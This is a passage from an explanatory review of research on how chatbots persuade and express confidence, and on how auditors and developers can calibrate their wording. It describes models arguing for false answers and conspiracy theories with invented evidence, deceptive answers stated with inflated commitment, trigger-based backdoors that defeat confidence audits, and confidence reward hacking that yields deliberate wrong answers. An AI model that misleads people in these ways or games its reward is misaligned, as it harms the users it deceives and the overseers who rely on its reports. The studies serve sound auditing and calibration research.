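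To find out why Claude was more persuasive than humans, the researchers counted words that express doubt or conviction. Claude hedged less than the humans did, but how much persuaders hedged did not predict whether people followed them. People were more likely to follow persuaders who used more extreme words, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude's heavier use of these words statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point advantage. This analysis was exploratory, and the counts ignored context. Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for humans, and DeepSeek used more extreme words than Claude but persuaded fewer people. The results tentatively suggest that strong conviction persuades people, but they don't support the idea that hedging less does.

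Participants became more resistant to the models as the quiz went on, mainly when the models argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Some of the gap may exist because these people were harder to persuade to begin with. But it suggests that people trust a chatbot less after catching it arguing for something false, which they could do here because they often knew the answer.

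Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied claims that people were less able to check. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these two changes did not differ significantly, and the standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

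In the experiment without safeguards, people's trust in generative AI rose slightly more after the model promoted the conspiracy theory than after it debunked it. But across all the conversations in which models did as instructed, trust was slightly higher after debunking, so the effect on trust is uncertain. The effect on belief is much clearer. It was also reversible, since belief fell below its starting level when the model later corrected its false claims.

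Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in this experiment, belief rose by 5.1 points. The model could mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, much as the shop's chatbot could by hedging a true answer, and checking each statement separately would miss both.

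Newer models responded very differently when the researchers told them to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore train a model to resist a deployer who wants to mislead people, at least about conspiracy theories. The experiments varied which side a model argued and how truthful it was, but not how sure it sounded, so they don't show whether a model would also refuse to exaggerate its confidence.

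### Commitment without belief

Asad and colleagues asked models two questions about each answer: how likely it was to be correct, and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The team calls the replies belief $b$ and commitment $c$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between them

$$\Gamma = c - b$$

A positive gap means that a model reports more commitment to defending an answer than confidence that it is true. Both numbers are self-reports, so neither directly measures the model's internal state or the wording of its answers. In a separate test, though, commitment tracked how confident answers sounded to human readers.

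The main results come from two open models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, in scenarios with conflicting incentives or pressure to mislead. Nobody told the models to give false answers. Another language model classified some of the answers as deceptive. For those answers, the average gap was positive in all eight comparisons, ranging from 0.03 to 0.31. For the remaining answers, it was negative in all eight.

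Instructions could widen the gap between Qwen's commitment to an answer and its belief in it. When the team asked Qwen for false answers that seemed honest, its average commitment on one set of questions was 0.44 and its average belief was 0.07. When the team also asked for maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief was 0.05. Fine-tuning could widen the gap too. The team trained Qwen on about 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option, without mentioning confidence or telling it to deceive. On one test set, the share of its deceptive answers with high commitment rose from 5% to 40%, while average belief barely changed.

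Human annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, and in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. The answers also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the commitment persuaded them. But it suggests that a model can report doubt about an answer and still present it in a way that people find worth following.

### Auditing an answer's style

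Defenders of matched style can reply that it makes abuse easier to catch. In the default style, a company can use a firm tone without breaking any promise. Under matched style, the company has said what firm wording means, so an auditor can compare each answer's expressed confidence with the model's internal confidence. This ties the tone to a claim that can be proved false. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, people stopped excusing nonverbal overconfidence when it was tied to such a claim. If breaking the rule also carries a penalty, companies have a reason not to misuse firm wording.

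This comparison would flag the recommendation of a charger the model has low confidence in and the hedge about the rival's product. It would miss a wrong answer that sounds as sure as the model is, which an auditor can find only by checking the facts. An auditor who looked only at the shop's own products could also miss the looser rule for them, because the model would still be more confident in the ones it recommended firmly. To find that rule, the auditor has to compare the shop's products with other products.

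From outside, that takes some work. For the gap between 95% and 80% accuracy to exceed two standard errors, the auditor needs $n$ firm answers of each kind, where

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.20}{n}} < 0.15, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > 36.9$$

That means checking the facts behind at least 74 answers. An auditor who can see the model's internal confidence could expose the different rule with a handful of readings, because three quarters of the shop's firm recommendations would fall below the usual threshold of 0.90.

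What an auditor can test depends on access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the chatbot | Rate how sure answers sound, ask the same question repeatedly, and ask the model how likely its answer is to be right |
| Token probabilities | Compute answer probabilities and P(True) |
| Hidden states | Train probes to detect doubt or deception |
| The deployer's instructions and thresholds | See whether some subjects or products have their own rule |
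| A sample of real conversations | Check that customers get the same treatment as the auditor |

Even with the simplest access to a model, its reported belief can help identify deceptive answers. In the experiments by Asad and colleagues, low reported belief identified them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM. It did better than commitment or average token probability, and P(True) came close in only one of four comparisons. The labels came from a language model and matched those of three other models on only 70% to 82% of a sample, so these scores depend partly on how one defines deception.

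A deployer could also instruct the chatbot to report high belief. An auditor with access to the underlying model can counter this by showing the model the question and answer again without the deployer's instructions. When Asad and colleagues removed the original context, the models still reported lower average belief in deceptive answers (0.16 to 0.56) than in the others (0.77 to 0.81).

Training a model to believe a falsehood would defeat this check. The team tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models had average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For one of the two, reported belief, commitment and token probabilities each separated false answers from true ones only about as well as chance. If a company trained a chatbot this way about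 its own products, the chatbot could pass any comparison of its wording with these measures of confidence. An auditor would therefore also need to test it on product questions with known answers.

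## Correcting confidence before putting it into words

A developer can use questions with known answers to correct a model's confidence as well as to show where it is wrong. The main reply to the objection against matched style is that the developer can make this correction first, then match the wording to the corrected value. If answers with an internal confidence of 0.90 are right only 70% of the time, the developer has them worded to express 70% confidence.

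### From a draft to a rewritten answer

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that does both steps. It works on finished answers, so it doesn't require retraining the model.

The system first measures how sure a draft sounds. Three small language models each rate it three times, with instructions to ignore whether the statement is true. The system then fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, to the ratings. The curve's mean $\mu$ is how sure the draft sounds on average, and its concentration $\kappa$ is higher when the ratings agree. The system can also start from internal confidence, which it measures by drawing 20 answers, grouping them by meaning, and using either the token probabilities in the largest group or that group's share of the samples.

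Next it corrects the mean by Platt scaling:

$$\mu' = \sigma\!\left(w\,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The team fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression on answers already marked right or wrong. With invented values of $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.25$, a mean of 0.90 becomes 0.70 and a mean of 0.60 becomes 0.49. The concentration stays the same.

The system must then find words that convey 0.70. The team built a lexicon by having a language model put each hedge in 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The restaurant serves delicious food", and asking the three raters to rate them. The system shortlists the 30 hedges with average ratings closest to the corrected mean, then picks the five whose spread of ratings fits best. Another language model rewrites the draft in the tone of those hedges while keeping its meaning.

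Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models. They fitted the correction on the first 30% of each question set and tested it on the rest. The correction worked best when it started from agreement between samples. In that case, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the wording fell from 0.21 to 0.10 on MMLU exam questions, from 0.32 to 0.13 on reading comprehension, and from 0.37 to 0.20 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Just telling the models to hedge when unsure made little difference, except for Gemma 4 on MMLU.

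The team also reports better "faithfulness", but measures it against the truth instead of the model's internal confidence. Its score is the change in a reader's belief on learning whether the answer was right, weighted by how much readers agree:

$$\text{FD} = \kappa \cdot \text{KL}\big(\text{belief after learning the truth}\,\|\,\text{belief before}\big)$$

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and lower scores are better. Wrong answers scored 2.93 when raters agreed that they sounded about 0.81 sure, and 0.49 when they sounded about 0.66 sure and raters agreed little. The measure therefore gives worse scores to confident-sounding errors, the kind that worry critics of matched style. The reported improvement is up to 66%, but its size is uncertain. For MMLU, one table gives 22%, while the figures for individual models imply about 44%.

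No people read the rewritten answers. The raters' scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on a separate set of statements. This is good evidence about the tone of common hedges, but not about what readers would believe or do.

The lexicon seems to matter. When the team gave the rewriting model the same target but let it choose its own hedges, the result followed the target much less closely. This fits Liu and Cohan's finding that the average internal confidence behind models' different hedges was similar, even though the models' internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1. Larger models showed a few separate levels, so a developer who lets the model choose its hedges may get only a few distinguishable degrees of doubt.

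### Faithful to which number

*MetaFaith* instead leaves the model's confidence as it is and improves faithfulness, the match between confidence and wording. It uses a language model to write standing instructions that describe the chatbot as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On questions about obscure entities, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness was 0.57 with a simple request to express uncertainty and 0.75 with these instructions. Without the language about self-awareness, the instructions reached 0.68 to 0.69, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy stayed about the same across the models tested. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, though the answers people prefer may not be the ones that help them catch errors.

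The same study tested methods designed to improve calibration on four models and four question sets, where faithfulness started between 0.51 and 0.62. The prompting method mentioned earlier, in which the model states facts and reflects on them, cut faithfulness to between 0.17 and 0.29. Another method, which gives more weight to the most relevant words when computing confidence, cut it to between 0.10 and 0.17. A model that sounds firm about everything scores about 0.5 on this measure, so values this low may come partly from the scale of the new confidence scores. Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, left faithfulness unchanged or higher in 11 of 16 cases, so the conflict between calibration and faithfulness depends on the method.

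But when a model is overconfident, the wording can't match both its raw confidence and the actual odds that it's right, as an earlier example showed. A developer who corrects the confidence gives readers a better estimate of the odds, but the wording no longer reports the model's raw confidence. This seems a good tradeoff because readers usually want the odds, as long as the developer says which number the wording is based on.

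### Training a model to state the odds

A developer can also train the model to give better confidence in the first place. A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if, on average, the best score comes from stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence $q$ and the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a correct answer:

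$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An answer with a 0.60 chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.60, and 0.27 if it states 0.90. An answer with a 0.70 chance scores 0.49 on average if the model states 0.70. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right.

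Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 factual questions with background paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from most questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Averaged over six other question sets, ECE was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it, so the term still improved calibration, but calibration was much worse than on the first set.

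The model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which may have helped. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. Both methods teach the model to state a number, which a developer would still have to turn into words.

### When a wrong answer earns more

A badly chosen reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a developer gives the Brier term twice the weight. A model that tries its best and honestly states its chances then earns

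$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.50. If the model instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Honest effort, normal weight | Honest effort, double weight | Deliberate wrong answer at zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

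Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. Let a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. The model has no incentive to cheat if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

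The first part ensures that no other stated confidence scores higher than the honest one. The second requires a right answer to score at least as high as a wrong one even when the stated confidence is close to zero. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, the same then holds at every level. For a Brier term with weight $k$, a right answer at zero confidence scores $1-k$ and a wrong one scores 0, so $k$ must be at most 1.

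Tan and colleagues then trained small models with safe and unsafe rewards. On questions with some background paragraphs removed, Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 63% of the easy questions, 42% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones with the normal weight, but 53%, 23% and 10% with double weight. Near the end of training with double weight, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence instead of guessing. Double weight reduced its accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did no visible damage on another, so developers can't count on a model missing the loophole.

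The usual measures of confidence can make this failure look like a success. Gemma 4 E2B had an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 30% with double weight, compared with 0.73 and 42% with normal weight. The AUROC was higher with double weight because the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about half the questions, and those answers are easy to separate from right ones. When the team trained the same model on a scoring rule alone, with no reward for correctness, its ECE was 0.005 and it got nothing right. Its answers would not mislead anyone, but readers would lose all the correct answers the model could have given.

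Meeting the condition removes the incentive to cheat, but it does not guarantee good calibration or protect accuracy. One of the safe rewards penalised overconfidence only slightly, and Gemma's average confidence ended up 39 points above its accuracy. Another safe reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

### Why rescaling keeps the same ranking

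Platt scaling with a positive $w$ keeps confidences in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, as recalibration did on the specialist medical questions. In the earlier example with five answers, the right answers had confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, and the wrong ones had 0.70 and 0.40. The invented correction above changes these to 0.70, 0.61 and 0.44 for the right answers and 0.54 and 0.39 for the wrong ones. The wrong answer now at 0.54 still ranks above the right answer now at 0.44, so AUROC is still 5/6.

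The experiments by Yeh and colleagues show the same limit. Correcting how sure the drafts already sounded raised the AUROC of the wording from 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and lowered it by 0.01 on both reading comprehension and TruthfulQA. Using agreement between samples instead brought it to 0.64 on MMLU, 0.59 on reading comprehension and 0.66 on TruthfulQA. That improvement came from using a more informative measure, since rescaling alone can't produce it.

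Rescaling can still protect readers. If it lowers the stated confidence of a group of answers from 0.90 to 0.70, a reader who checks everything below 0.75 will now check the whole group, including the errors the model was confident about. But the reader must also check the group's correct answers, because they have the same stated confidence as the errors.

Fitting the correction takes a lot of marked answers. By the usual test of two standard errors, measuring an accuracy of 70% to within five points takes

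$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} = 336$$

answers at that level of confidence. The questions must also resemble those that users will ask, since corrections can fail on new subjects. In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, a correction fitted on MMLU reduced ECE on TruthfulQA by 34%, compared with 45% for one fitted on TruthfulQA itself. This is encouraging, but the models were overconfident on all three question sets, so lowering their confidence helped everywhere. On a subject where a model is underconfident, the same correction would make matters worse.

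### Remedies that add information

A developer can improve the ranking by using information that the original confidence left out, such as the subject of the question. In the earlier example, a model gave 1,000 answers at 0.90 and got 97% of its history answers right but only 62% of its answers about drug doses. A single correction can't separate the two groups, because all the answers start at the same confidence. If the developer fits a separate correction for each subject, which requires marked answers for each, history answers move to 0.97 and dose answers to 0.62. This raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.81. Of the 100 errors, the 76 about doses now carry a lower confidence, but the wrong history answers still sound firm.

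A second model can also help. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether the answers of their correctness-trained model were right, and compared it with other sources of confidence:

| Source of confidence | AUROC, training task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, training task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the correctness-trained model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
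| Token probabilities of its answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Probe on its hidden states | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained as a classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated by the model trained with the Brier term | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The classifier did much better than the first model's stated confidence, but it did less well on tasks it wasn't trained on. Using it also requires running two large models. It started from the same base model as the one it judged, so the two may share misconceptions. A classifier built on a different model might catch more of them, but the study didn't test one. On the training task, token probabilities ranked answers best despite their poor calibration. Rescaling works well for such a measure because the ranking is already useful and only the numbers are wrong.

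Looking up a source can add information that none of the models involved has. In the hundred-answer example, suppose a check confirms 51 of the 54 confident answers that are right and mistakenly confirms two of the six that are wrong. The chatbot could state the 53 confirmed answers firmly, and 96% of them would be right. It would hedge the other seven, three of which are right. The four errors among them would carry a warning that rescaling could not have given them. The two errors that were confirmed would become more convincing, since a reader who knew the system's record would give them a 96% chance of being right instead of 90%.

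These numbers are invented, and a real check could do worse if the source is wrong or the model misreads it. On the specialist medical questions, the model still got about three quarters of its answers wrong after consulting medical texts. A sourced answer can therefore still need a hedge, and the developer has to measure how often sourced answers are right, as with any other sign of confidence.

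### What to tell readers about the test

If a chatbot's wording is based on a corrected confidence score, readers need to know where the correction came from. The statement "Our confidence is calibrated" gives them very little information, because it holds only for the questions in the test. A more useful notice would include the error rate for firmly worded answers, such as "In our test of 400 questions about drug interactions, 12% of the answers worded this firmly were wrong." It should also include the date and model version, since a correction fitted to one version may not work for the next.

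The error rate for firm answers should be reported separately for each subject, along with the number of answers it is based on, since an overall figure can hide a subject where the chatbot does poorly. The chatbot should also mark answers on untested subjects. If it checks sources for only some answers, it should mark the ones it checked, or readers may assume that it checked them all.

Nobody has yet shown that such a notice would work. In the photo experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, telling people that an AI was overconfident made them reject good advice as well as bad. Correcting the wording itself might avoid some of that, because readers would not have to adjust for the overconfidence themselves. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same answers with corrected and uncorrected wording, each with and without the notice, and count the wrong answers they accept and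 the right ones they reject.
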